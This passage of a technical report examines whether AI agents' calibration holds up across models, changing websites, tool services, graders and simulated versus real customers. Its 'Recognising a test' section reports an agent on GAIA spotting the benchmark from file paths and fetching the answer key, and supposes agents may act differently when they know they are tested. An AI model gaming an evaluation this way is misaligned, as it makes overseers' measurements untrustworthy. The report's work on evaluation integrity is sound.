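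The difference in ECE between 0.118 and 0.142 is also small for a test of this size. If GAIA's 165 tasks were spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecast would have an ECE of about 0.08 by chance. The calibrator fitted on GAIA also had at most about 130 training runs, while the general one had over 3,400. The result still shows that a pooled calibrator can be as well calibrated on a new benchmark as one fitted on a small sample from it, which is useful for a team with few labelled runs.

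Pooling probably helps because it trains the calibrator on both easy and hard tasks. Runs on hard benchmarks probably look different from runs on easy ones, so a pooled calibrator can learn to give the hard kind lower confidence. On the seven pooled benchmarks, the 48 features gave an AUROC of 0.843, higher than the reduced calibrators reached on any one of the seven. The five length features alone gave 0.783. Pooling would not help in this way if the features did not reflect what made live requests hard.

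Most of these benchmarks consist of questions with checkable answers. GAIA adds tools and websites, but the agent still produces an answer to be checked. None of the eight requires the agent to change a customer's booking or modify a codebase, tasks that can fail because the agent does something it shouldn't. The calibrator also can't be used when the provider withholds token probabilities.

### The same tasks, a different agent

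A team may replace its agent's model several times a year while its tasks stay much the same. Cao's single-author preprint from September 2026 tests what happens in this situation to an external predictor, which reads the record of a run and forecasts its outcome. It does not measure the agents' own stated confidence.

The data are public records of agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which automatic tests check the agent's fix. Ten models attempted every issue, and 4,989 of the 5,000 runs were usable. The predictor has two sets of decision trees, one to estimate the probability of success and one to estimate the probability of failure. After each step, they use 435 features computed from the task description, the agent's actions so far and the responses to them. The features exclude the benchmark's reference solutions.

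The predictor is meant to save money by ending runs early. As soon as either probability reaches 0.95, the rule stops the run and records the forecast. If neither does, the run continues to its end without a forecast. The audit therefore tests calibration only at high confidence, the level at which an airline would let an agent act alone.

Cao held out each of the ten models in turn, fitted the predictor and its calibration on the other nine, and applied both to the held-out model. This gave 2,822 early forecasts, and 2,167 runs ended without one.

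| Forecast | Number | Correct | Mean confidence | Gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2,465 | 95% | 0.966 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| Failure | 357 | 85% | 0.961 | 0.106 | 0.042 |

The last column applies the odds correction for label shift. The correction helped the failure forecasts, but the success forecasts had little gap to remove. Using the failure forecasts to end evaluation runs early would have stopped 52 runs that would have succeeded. From these totals alone, a team might conclude that the predictor is safe to use with a new model, at least for forecasting success.

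Calibration was worse for some individual models. When the predictor forecast success for gpt-5-mini, its mean confidence was 0.97, but only 78% of the runs succeeded. The correction reduced this gap only from 0.186 to 0.142. The pooled gap was just 0.019 because gpt-5-mini accounted for under a tenth of all success forecasts. Two models from the Claude family had gaps of about 0.11 on failure forecasts, which the correction hardly changed.

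In this first test, each model had its own predictor, fitted on a different set of nine models, so some of the differences could have come from the fitting. To rule this out, Cao took each of the 45 possible pairs of models, fitted one predictor on the other eight models, and applied it to both models in the pair. The median difference between the two models' corrected gaps was 0.018 for success forecasts and 0.039 for failure forecasts, both below the 0.05 that Cao had set in advance as the sign of a widespread problem.

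The gap persisted in two cases. Success forecasts for gpt-5-mini had a median corrected gap of 0.138 over nine partners, and failure forecasts for claude-opus-4.6 had a median of 0.111 over eight. Every gap in both groups was positive, and the gaps kept their sign when Cao resampled the tasks or split them in half. Cao concludes that lost calibration was concentrated in a few combinations of model and forecast, not spread across all new agents.

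In the worst case, gpt-5-mini's success forecasts, the gap grew from 0.113 at a stopping threshold of 0.90 to 0.138 at 0.95 and 0.170 at 0.975. A team that responded to early mistakes by raising the threshold would have stopped fewer runs but been more misled about the ones it stopped. There were fewer forecasts at the higher thresholds, but the interval for the gap excludes zero at every threshold.

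Cao then looked for the same two cases on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, using 15,889 runs by 29 models in the same scaffold. For each model, Cao fitted the predictor on the other 28. The test confirmed neither case. The predictor made no early success forecasts for gpt-5-mini, so there was no gap to measure. For claude-opus-4.6 it made 45 failure forecasts, and the corrected gap was 0.062, with an interval from −0.109 to 0.256, which includes both zero and the 0.111 found on SWE-bench.

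Only one of the 29 models, gemini-3-pro-preview, had a clearly large gap on TerminalBench, and it was in the other direction. All 23 failure forecasts for that model were correct, while their corrected confidence averaged 0.89. The agents succeeded on only about a third of the TerminalBench runs, which may be why the predictor so rarely reached 0.95 for success. The result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the SWE-bench findings. Cao also notes that the TerminalBench data may overlap with data used to develop the original predictor, so it isn't a fully independent test.

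### Different training and a different scaffold

A model can also change because its developer keeps training it. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoCal, which trains a calibrator on the answers that a model produces during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. A checker marks each answer, and the calibrator, a small separate network, learns to predict the mark from the model's hidden states, the internal values that the model computes while it writes. This does not affect the model's own training.

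They tested it on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, at several stages of training on about 40,000 maths problems. A calibrator fitted on data up to one stage still worked at others. In six such combinations, the ECE was between 0.092 and 0.119, compared with 0.096 at the final stage with all the data. The AUROC was between 0.869 and 0.893.

Transfer was less dependable when the model had been trained by a different method. Two other methods teach a model to state its own confidence during the same kind of training. CoCal improved on the stated confidence of models trained by one of them at all three stages tested, but for the other it clearly helped only at the earliest stage. The second method makes the model write out reasoning about its confidence, which Ni and colleagues suggest changes the hidden states more. If so, two models that solve the same tasks equally often could still need different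 calibrators.

CoCal's results on new tasks are also more encouraging than those of the Salesforce transfers. When the researchers moved it from maths to factual questions, the model's average accuracy fell from 64% to 31%, but one version's average ECE only rose from 0.103 to 0.104. The ECE of a calibrator with the same design, fitted only on answers from the fully trained model, rose from 0.120 to 0.176. The researchers suggest that CoCal benefits from seeing the model's earlier mistakes, which become scarce as the model improves. This resembles the benefit of pooling easy and hard benchmarks. The average hides differences between datasets, with an ECE of 0.032 on one set of factual questions and 0.143 on another.

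These were single answers to maths and factual questions, with no tools or long runs. The method also needs access to hidden states, so a company that uses a commercial model through its provider's interface usually can't apply it.

There is less evidence on what happens when the scaffold changes and the model doesn't. The Salesforce researchers ran GPT-4.1 on GPQA in a second, more elaborate scaffold, and their method improved calibration there too, but they did not report fitting a calibrator in one scaffold and using it in the other. Cao's TerminalBench test deliberately kept the scaffold fixed.

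Scaffold changes can alter an agent's success rate, as Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows. The tracker is the public results page of the team behind the reliability study by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues. While checking their scaffold for GAIA, the team found that the agent failed every task with an Excel file because one software import was missing, and they fixed it. A calibrator fitted before the fix could have learned that these tasks always fail, which would have made it badly underconfident about them afterwards, even though the model hadn't changed.

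### The same agents on two benchmarks

The tracker also scores the team's 15 agents on τ-bench and GAIA, with a maximum calibration score of 1. Across these agents, accuracy and calibration tend to go together. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, had the lowest overall calibration score, 0.36. But the most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scored 0.80, while an agent with 74.6% accuracy had the highest score, 0.93.

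The agents are overconfident on τ-bench and better calibrated on GAIA, and Princeton reports that an agent's scores on each aspect of reliability vary substantially between the two benchmarks. An agent that is reliable on open-ended tasks may struggle with structured customer service, or the reverse. This evidence is weaker than a transfer experiment would provide, because the benchmarks differ in more than their tasks.

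Some of the difference between benchmarks may come from errors in the benchmarks. When the Princeton team restricted its evaluation to verified tasks without grading errors, predictability improved for almost all the agents.

### Longer tasks

Live tasks may also take more steps than tested ones. A customer may change several bookings in one conversation, while a benchmark has one request per task. Lin and colleagues' search agent drifted from underconfidence to overconfidence within six steps, and they found a drift towards overconfidence in much longer runs too. A calibration figure from short runs may therefore not apply to long ones.

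On ALFWorld, the simulated household, they compared forecasts of success from the first ten steps with those from the last ten:

| Model | Success rate | Gap, steps 1–10 | Gap, steps 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

Both models became far more overconfident late in the run, partly because easy tasks finish early. The runs that reach step 41 are mostly going badly, and the agents' forecasts didn't fall enough to reflect that. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap also grew on the HotpotQA questions, from 0.25 at early steps to 0.61 at late ones, although the late group had only 13 forecasts.

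Pooling all the steps can make such an agent look well calibrated. Take Qwen's two gaps and ignore the steps between. If 78% of the forecasts came from early steps and 22% from late ones, the average gap would be

0.78 × (−0.12) + 0.22 × 0.42 ≈ 0

If longer live tasks made the split between the two stages even, the average gap would be 0.15, though the agent's confidence at each stage would be unchanged. This is the same problem as a change in task mix, except that it involves the position in the run instead of the type of task.

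Recalibrating on pooled data doesn't solve this problem. On HotpotQA, Lin and colleagues adjusted the forecasts of another Qwen model with a single curve fitted to all steps. The ECE fell from 0.125 to 0.028, which looks nearly perfect, but only the gaps at early steps shrank, while those at late steps barely changed. These results compare early and late steps on the same benchmark, not short and long tasks, so any estimate of how much calibration would worsen on longer live tasks is an extrapolation. A team can check for the problem by calculating the gap separately for each range of steps.

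### Recognising a test

An agent may also behave differently if its input reveals that it is being tested. The Princeton team found that its GAIA scaffold revealed this through the files that come with many GAIA tasks, because it gave the agent their full file paths, which included the benchmark's name. The agent could also open a folder containing the correct answers, and in many cases it went straight to a website that hosts a copy of them.

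If an agent finds a benchmark's answer key, it succeeds on tasks that it couldn't otherwise do, and a calibrator fitted on those runs learns to assign high confidence to them. A live customer's request has no answer key, so the same confidence would be too high. The Princeton team has since removed the answers from the folder, hidden the benchmark's name and blocked common sites that host copies.

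Even without access to the answers, an agent that knows the benchmark's name might work more carefully, or report higher confidence on tasks that resemble ones in its training data. The tracker doesn't isolate this effect, because the team fixed the exposed name, the answer leaks and several software faults in the same round of changes. Measuring it would require running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the name visible, blocking the answers both times, and comparing the calibration gaps.

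## Web agents on changing websites

Suppose the airline also wants its agent to find hotel rooms for stranded passengers. The airline controls its own booking system but not the hotels' websites, and hotel companies can redesign a page, change a price or block automated visitors at any time. An agent that was well calibrated on these sites in spring may be badly calibrated by autumn, even if nobody has changed it.

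Website changes can affect a calibration figure in three ways. The agent may succeed more or less often. It may succeed just as often, but the grader may reject correct work because the benchmark's stored answers are out of date. The benchmark's maintainers may remove or rewrite tasks that no longer work, which changes the task mix. Researchers have measured all three effects, but they recorded success but not confidence. Any calibration gap derived from their figures therefore assumes that confidence stayed the same when success changed. Only one study, of agents that search for information, measured confidence both in a local test environment and on the web.

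### Redesigned websites

Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop for *TIMEWARP* to isolate the effect of a redesign. Each site has six versions that imitate web design from different eras, modelled on snapshots from the Internet Archive. Some early versions put the search box at the bottom of the page, and the fifth version of the shop shows pop-up advertisements. The articles, products and tasks are the same in every version, so differences in success between versions come from the interface.

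The table shows how often Qwen-3 4B, a small open-weight model, succeeded on each version, both without extra training and after training on recordings of a stronger agent solving tasks on particular versions.

| Trained on | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No versions | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
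| Version 5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

The agent trained on version 1 succeeded on 23% of tasks in that version but only 10% in version 5. If it had reported a confidence of 0.23 on every task, it would have been calibrated on version 1 and overconfident by 0.13 on version 5. The untrained agent's success rate varied by less than five percentage points across versions, with no steady decline. Chance could explain differences of that size, since the test has only 103 tasks per version. An agent trained on five versions had nearly the same success rate on the sixth, which it had never seen.

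How an agent reads the page also affects its success across versions of a website. Across the versions, Qwen-3 VL 8B, a model that accepts images, succeeded on 20.4% to 27.8% of tasks when it read the page's code. When it worked from screenshots with labelled buttons and links, it succeeded on 2.6% to 21.4%. A calibration figure measured for the screenshot agent on one version would therefore be a poor guide to the same agent on another. People succeeded on about 97% of the tasks in every version, so the redesigns had not made the tasks impossible.

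The experiment tested small models that failed most tasks, on site versions ranging from the early web to the present. A stronger agent might adapt better, and a hotel site is unlikely to change that much in a year. Still, the experiment shows that training an agent on one version of a site can make its success rate, and so its calibration, more sensitive to a redesign.

### Services that return different results

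Many agents reach online services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools and data. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) had an agent solve tasks on live MCP servers and recorded its trajectories. They later repeated the tool calls from 246 of these trajectories, without a language model, and compared the new results with the old ones.

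Of the 938 calls that completed on 113 servers, 33% returned the same result as before and 67% worked but returned something different. Another 0.4% were broken, meaning that the interface had changed or the data had disappeared.

| Type of service | Calls | Identical | Different | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 29 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Finance and markets | 74 | 58% | 42% | 0% |
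| Geography and weather | 30 | 27% | 60% | 13% |
| Law and compliance | 432 | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Government statistics | 61 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Science and health | 47 | 19% | 81% | 0% |
| All services | 938 | 33% | 67% | 0.4% |

Law servers supplied almost half of the calls. Without them, the identical share would be about 38%. The researchers couldn't identify why another 320 calls failed, and they left these out of the percentages. If all of those failures were permanent, 26% of calls would be broken.

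An agent can still succeed when a result changes. For example, someone who asks for today's exchange rate wants a different answer from yesterday's. So the 67% measures how quickly stored results go out of date, not how much success falls. It also shows that services rarely signal a change with an error, so an agent often gets no cue to lower its confidence. MCP servers are not ordinary web pages, so the rates could differ for a hotel site.

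The benchmark may also be easier than live use, because it gives the agent the tools each task needs along with a few distractors. In a separate test, the researchers put those tools in a catalogue of 1,168 and had a search program choose eight for each task. The success rates of four models fell by 16 to 23 points. The best model dropped from 54.0% to 30.7%, so if its average confidence had stayed at 0.54, it would have been overconfident by 0.23. When the search program left out a required tool, only one of 1,905 attempts succeeded. An agent may not be able to tell that the right tool exists but is missing from its list.

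### Blocked and unreachable sites

Some websites block automated visitors with CAPTCHAs, puzzles designed to tell people from programs. WebVoyager, a widely used live benchmark with 643 tasks on 15 websites, aimed to exclude such sites. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark in *Emergence WebVoyager* and found that excluding them is becoming harder to guarantee. They also found that research groups handle blocked runs differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

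Whether a benchmark counts blocked runs can create a calibration gap by itself. Suppose sites block 10% of an agent's runs and the agent succeeds on 80% of the rest. A benchmark that leaves out blocked runs gives a success rate of 80%. A customer trying to book a hotel room counts a blocked run as a failure, so the success rate in use is 72%, and an agent calibrated on the benchmark is overconfident by 0.08.

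An agent's operator can also cause the blocking. In an earlier test, Kamiński and colleagues lost nine out of ten Wikipedia trajectories because their own simultaneous requests triggered the site's rate limit. They then sent requests to each server one at a time. A company that runs hundreds of agents at once could hit rate limits that a small benchmark run never reaches, and those failures would happen together.

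Even without blocking, two people can get different versions of the same site. For example, Akkil and colleagues note that ESPN may hide a sport from its homepage depending on the visitor's location. European visitors often have to respond to a cookie banner first. A benchmark run from a data centre in one country may therefore overstate or understate how often the agent succeeds for customers elsewhere.

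### Answer keys that go out of date

WebVoyager has more than 75 tasks with fixed dates, many of which have passed. One is to find a hotel in Bali for 1 to 4 January 2024, which no agent can now do. Another is to find locksmiths that are "open now", so the correct answer depends on the hour and time zone.

In other tasks, the agent can still find a correct answer, but the answer key no longer matches it. Kamiński and colleagues had people review the questions and reference answers for 750 tasks. The reviewers judged 99% of the questions valid, but only 79% of the reference answers fully correct. Some of the rest may have been wrong from the start, and the reviewers agreed less closely on the answers than on the questions.

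Suppose a grader rejected every correct result in the other 21% of tasks and accepted no wrong ones. The measured success rate would then be 0.79 times the true rate. A perfectly calibrated agent that succeeded on 80% of tasks would appear to succeed on 63%, so it would look overconfident by 17 percentage points. The gap would be 19 points for tasks with a true success rate of 90% and only 6 points at 30%. Outdated keys therefore distort measured calibration most at high confidence, where the airline lets the agent act alone.

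An outdated answer key can also cause a wrong answer to be marked correct. An agent that repeats an old fact from its training data matches the key, while one that checks the current site does not. Wrong answers marked correct and correct answers marked wrong can partly cancel each other's effect on the apparent gap.

DynamicMCPBench checks an agent's actions instead of using answer keys. For each task, it lists the effects that a successful run should produce, such as a call to a suitable tool or a particular value in a tool's result. This method also makes mistakes. Reviewers examined all 750 results from one model and agreed with the automatic grader on 74% of them. They agreed with about 95% of its passes, so most disagreements were over results it had marked as failures.

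These figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on calibration. The grader passed 48.5% of that model's tasks. If 5% of those passes were wrong and all the remaining disagreement came from good runs that the grader failed, the reviewers would have passed about 70%. A model calibrated to the reviewers' judgments would then look overconfident by about 0.21 when scored by the grader. The researchers advise reading the benchmark's success rates as lower bounds.

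### Language models as judges

Live benchmarks often use a language model to judge whether a run succeeded, because the correct result keeps changing. Xue and colleagues (2025), as cited by Akkil and colleagues, found that WebVoyager's automatic evaluation disagrees with a human annotator on 20–40% of results.

The disagreement rate alone doesn't show how the judge affects calibration. If an agent's true success rate is 70% and the judge disagrees with people on 20% of the agent's runs, the measured rate is 50% when all the disagreements are successes that the judge rejects, and 90% when they are all failures that it accepts. An agent calibrated at 0.7 could therefore look overconfident or underconfident by 0.2. If the two kinds of error are equally common, the measured rate is correct, although the measured AUROC usually still falls.

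Akkil and colleagues use human judges, who grade each task against written success criteria. The judges agreed 95.9% of the time. Human judging is slower and more expensive than automatic grading, but it is much less likely to produce a false calibration gap.

### Tasks that maintainers remove or rewrite

Removing broken tasks is reasonable, but it changes the success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of WebVoyager's 643 tasks, or about 450. If a team drops 75 tasks with fixed dates, all of which the agent had failed, the agent's success rate rises to 450/568, or 79%. If the agent had reported 70% confidence on every task, it would go from calibrated to underconfident by 9 percentage points with no change in its behavior.

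Dropping easy tasks has the opposite effect. The audit found that about 15% of WebVoyager's tasks were relatively easy, such as finding the men's 100 metres world record, which a model may know without visiting any website. If the agent had completed all of these, removing them would lower its success rate from 70% to about 65%. An agent whose confidence was calibrated separately for easy, difficult and impossible tasks would stay calibrated through both changes.

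Removing a task makes a benchmark closer to real use if customers would never request that task, such as booking a hotel room for a past date. But customers will still request tasks that are merely difficult. If a team removes tasks as impossible because its own agent keeps failing them, its measured success rate will be too high for deployment, and a calibrator fitted on the remaining tasks will be overconfident.

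Rewriting a task can also change its difficulty. On many travel sites, an agent must click through a calendar month by month, so a date far in the future takes more steps. Some teams add eight months to WebVoyager's original dates, while many others don't say how they update them. Akkil and colleagues replaced the dates with templates that are filled in when the test starts, so the Bali hotel search always has a check-in date 20 days ahead. They also named the website the agent must use. In the original version, an agent that got stuck could switch to another site or a search engine, which a company might not allow.

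Emergence AI's revised version of the WebVoyager benchmark has 535 tasks. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator succeeded on 68.6% of them, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported for WebVoyager. The revision changed the tasks, the rules and the grading together, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of them. Emergence AI has also built a web agent, which gives it an interest in how competing agents are tested.

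Results also differed greatly between websites. Operator succeeded on every Apple task but on only 35% of the Booking.com tasks. If the airline used the overall success rate of 68.6% as the agent's confidence for hotel bookings, and the agent succeeded on only 35% of them, as it did on Booking.com, the agent would be overconfident by about 34 percentage points.

### Confidence with search and with code

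*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest direct test of calibration on the web. It first tests whether tools make a model more or less confident in its wrong answers, using three versions of the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-3B. One answered from memory, one received instructions for using a tool, and one was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers with the tool. Each version stated its confidence along with its answer.

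The researchers compared average confidence on questions that all three forms got wrong. Two question sets, NQ and HotpotQA, tested web search using a stored copy of Wikipedia. On two sets of mathematics problems, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, the model could write and run Python code.

| Questions | Tool | Success: memory → instructed → trained | Confidence when wrong: memory → instructed → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
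| NQ | Search | 15.5% → 34.3% → 43.1% | 0.879 → 0.901 → 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% → 22.4% → 27.4% | 0.859 → 0.911 → 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2% → 4.4% → 18.2% | 0.968 → 0.915 → 0.868 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4% → 48.6% → 77.0% | 0.971 → 0.913 → 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident. The differences between the memory and trained forms were statistically significant. The same pattern appeared when the researchers gave tools to a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, without further training. With search, its confidence in wrong answers rose only slightly, from 0.908 to 0.914 on NQ and from 0.846 to 0.863 on HotpotQA.

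Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the feedback each tool gives. Code that contains a mistake often produces an error message. A search almost always returns something, and the agent may treat having searched as evidence that its answer is right. In one example, the agent searched for when Bombay became Mumbai and found passages giving two dates, November 1995 and 6 March 1996. It chose the later date with a confidence of 95 out of 100, but the answer key listed 1995. Without search, it had also given a wrong date in 1996, but with a confidence of 80.

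However, calibration also depends on the model's confidence in its correct answers. If that was about the same as its confidence in wrong ones, the overall gap between confidence and success rate on NQ was about 0.72 from memory and 0.52 after training with search, because success rose more than confidence did. On HotpotQA the gap stayed close to 0.7. On MATH-500, telling the untrained model to use code probably widened the gap from about 0.34 to 0.43, because it solved fewer problems. The assumption of equal confidence seems reasonable, since the two trained search agents had measured ECEs of 0.528 and 0.699, close to the estimated gaps. So search made errors harder to spot from the agent's confidence, but it didn't always make the agent more overconfident overall.

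### From a local copy to the web

The researchers then trained agents to report better confidence. Their reward has one formula for correct answers and another for wrong ones, where q is the stated confidence:

correct: 1 + ½[1 − (1 − q)²]
wrong: −½q²

A correct answer earns between 1 and 1.5, and a wrong one earns between −0.5 and 0. As with the Brier score, the agent earns the most on average by reporting its honest probability of being correct. It also matters that a correct answer always earns at least 1 more than a wrong one. An earlier reward based on the Brier score gave 0 to both correct and wrong answers when the agent reported no confidence. One agent trained with that earlier reward had a low ECE of 0.091 on NQ, but its success rate was 22.3%, compared with 43.1% for the agent trained on accuracy alone.

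The researchers trained the agents with a local search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They then tested the agents on SimpleQA Verified, a checked subset of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, first with the same search engine and then with Serper, a commercial web search service.

| Model | Rewarded for | Success, local → web | ECE, local → web | AUROC, local → web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy | 34.8% → 76.2% | 0.610 → 0.213 | 0.702 → 0.659 |
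| Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy and confidence | 36.6% → 76.2% | 0.192 → 0.175 | 0.763 → 0.823 |
| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | 42.2% → 85.3% | 0.287 → 0.140 | 0.874 → 0.825 |
| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy and confidence | 41.8% → 85.0% | 0.106 → 0.034 | 0.929 → 0.765 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | 40.7% → 70.3% | 0.441 → 0.204 | 0.776 → 0.831 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy and confidence | 40.9% → 71.0% | 0.150 → 0.176 | 0.837 → 0.790 |
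| Qwen2.5-14B | Accuracy | 62.1% → 82.0% | 0.268 → 0.107 | 0.834 → 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Accuracy and confidence | 65.1% → 83.6% | 0.158 → 0.070 | 0.902 → 0.803 |

For all four models, the agents trained for confidence had a lower ECE on the web than those trained only for accuracy. Xuan and colleagues conclude that calibration learned locally carries over to noisy, real-world conditions.

The web was easier than the local environment, though, probably because an old copy of Wikipedia lacked many of the answers. Success rates rose by about 20 to 40 points, and a higher success rate by itself makes an overconfident agent look better calibrated. This happened with the 3B agent trained only for accuracy. Its success rate more than doubled, but its average confidence, calculated by adding its ECE to its success rate, was about 0.96 locally and 0.97 on the web. If it moved from the web to a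 harder environment, its calibration would worsen by about as much as it had improved.

The agents trained for confidence did better. ECE is at least as large as the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy, so an agent's ECE and accuracy limit what its average confidence could have been. The Qwen3-4B agent's average confidence was at most 0.52 locally and at least 0.82 on the web. It rose by at least 0.29 when the questions became easier to answer, so the agent was responding to the new environment.

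Ranking carried over less well. For three of the four models, the AUROC of the agents trained for confidence fell on the web. For the 4B and 7B models, these agents had a lower AUROC on the web than the agents trained only for accuracy.

The 3B agent's confidence scores also seem to have moved close to 0 or 1. Its ECE and Brier score on the web are both 0.175, and the two measures are equal when an agent reports only 0 and 1. With such an agent, the airline couldn't be stricter by raising its threshold from 0.6 to 0.8, because the result would be the same.

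The results were less encouraging on BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers, which the agents searched for in a different fixed collection of documents. The 3B agent trained for confidence succeeded on 6.5% of questions and had an ECE of 0.071, compared with 0.823 for the agent trained only for accuracy. Its confidence had fallen along with its success, but an agent that always reported zero confidence would have had an ECE of 0.065 at the same success rate. The confidence-trained agent's AUROC was 0.748, so its confidence still partly separated right answers from wrong ones. On WebWalkerQA, another set of difficult questions, its ECE was 0.033 but its AUROC was 0.498, no better than chance.

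These agents looked up short answers to a fixed list of questions. They didn't fill in forms, make bookings or deal with redesigned pages, and no real users were involved. The experiment is direct evidence that a search agent can stay calibrated when it moves from a local environment to the web, but it doesn't show that this holds when the web makes a task harder.

### Keeping a web benchmark up to date

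Benchmark maintainers have responded to the changing web in different ways, and the choice affects what a calibration figure means.

| Benchmark | How it deals with change | Effect on calibration figures |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, as many teams run it | Teams update old dates by hand, often without saying how | Results from two teams may reflect different tasks |
| Emergence WebVoyager | Templates set the dates, each task names its website, and people grade the runs | Tasks stay possible, but the websites still change between runs |
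| DynamicMCPBench | Agents get recorded tool results, and a separate check repeats the calls on live servers | Results are repeatable, but describe the services as they were |
| TimeWarp | Local copies of each site stay fixed, and researchers can add new versions | The effect of a redesign can be measured, but only for redesigns that someone has built |

DynamicMCPBench replays recorded results, so if an agent tries a valid route that the original agent never took, the recording contains no result for that call and the agent gets an error. The benchmark therefore fails some runs that would have worked on the live service, which would make an inventive agent look overconfident.

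A team could combine the two approaches by running its agent on recorded and live versions of the same tasks in the same week, with people grading both. If the agent is calibrated on the recordings but not on the live services, the services have probably changed. If it is miscalibrated on both, the team should look first at the agent or the grading rules. Repeating the comparison every few months would show how quickly a calibration figure goes out of date for each kind of site.

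## Customer-service agents with simulated and real users

An airline can copy its booking system for a test but not its customers, so customer-service benchmarks have a second language model play the customer. If real customers are harder to help, an agent that is calibrated with simulated customers will be overconfident with real ones, even if the requests, tools and company rules stay the same.

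Two research teams replaced the simulated customer with real people and compared how often the agent succeeded with each. Neither recorded how confident the agent was, so any conclusion about calibration drawn from their results is an inference.

### How τ-bench works

Both teams used the tasks from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. Each task has an instruction that only the simulated customer sees, such as to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The agent sees a written company policy and has tools that read or change a database. The airline database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The simulated customer can't see the agent's tool calls, and it ends the conversation by sending a stop signal.

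A program then compares the final database with the one correct final state. It also checks that the agent's messages included every fact the customer needed, such as the amount of a refund. The run succeeds only if it passes both checks. Yao and colleagues note that a run can pass even if the agent broke the policy, for example by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm.

This grading works only if each instruction allows a single outcome. The researchers therefore ran an agent on each task, read the conversation and reworded the instruction until they found no ambiguity. A real customer, however, may not know which card the refund should go to, or may decide halfway through the conversation.

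GPT-4o succeeded on 61.2% of the retail tasks, but the chance that it would succeed at the same task eight times in a row was under 25%. If every task had a 61.2% chance of success, that would happen only about 2% of the time. The tasks therefore differ greatly in difficulty, and a confidence of 0.61 on all of them would be calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell which tasks the agent is likely to fail.

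*MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, that adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools. The tasks represent technical support, where the agent and the customer troubleshoot together. A language model still plays the customer.

### Eighteen tasks with people

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to chat with a GPT-4o agent. Each participant received written instructions for four retail tasks. To select the tasks, the team first ran each of the benchmark's tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five.

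The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants and 50.0% of simulated conversations on the same 18 tasks. The overall difference is small because larger differences in opposite directions at individual difficulty levels partly cancel out. The absolute difference between success rates with simulated customers and with people averaged 15.1 percentage points across difficulty levels, weighted by the number of conversations with people.

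This measure is calculated like ECE, with the simulated success rate in place of confidence. An agent whose confidence in each task equaled its simulated success rate would be perfectly calibrated on the simulated runs but have an ECE of 0.151 with real users.

| Success with simulated customers | Success with US participants | Success expected on a rerun of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% | 14% |
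| 60% | 39.0% | 57% |
| 20%, 40%, 80% and 100% (average 60%) | about 50% | 57% |

The third row can be calculated from the overall figures if each level had the same number of conversations. If so, simulation overstated success at every level except the lowest.

The last column estimates how much of the difference comes from the small number of simulated runs. A task with a true success rate of 31% fails five times in a row 16% of the time. The group that never succeeded therefore includes some unlucky tasks that would do better on a rerun, even with the same simulated customer, and the group that always succeeded includes some lucky ones. If every success rate from 0 to 100% were equally common among the tasks, those that failed all five runs would succeed 14% of the time on the next attempt, and those that succeeded in all five would succeed 86% of the time. This regression to the mean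 would by itself produce an average error of about 9 points, more than half of the 15.1.

Under the same assumption, about 11 of the 18 tasks would be expected to move to a different difficulty level when rerun with an unchanged prompt. This casts doubt on another of the findings. The researchers told the simulated customer to use fewer polite phrases, reran the tasks, and found that 11 changed level. They concluded that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

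Regression to the mean can't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, since the estimate for those tasks barely changes. Simulation seems to have overstated success on tasks of medium difficulty. But there were only three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could account for much of a level's result.

An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 retail tasks with the same GPT-4o agent and four different models as the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent with an average confidence of 0.76 would look calibrated with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer and overconfident by 0.09 with Sonnet 3.7. The researchers couldn't tell whether the rate was higher with Sonnet 4.5 because that model is more capable or because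 it had seen the benchmark's tasks in training.

### Differences between groups of customers

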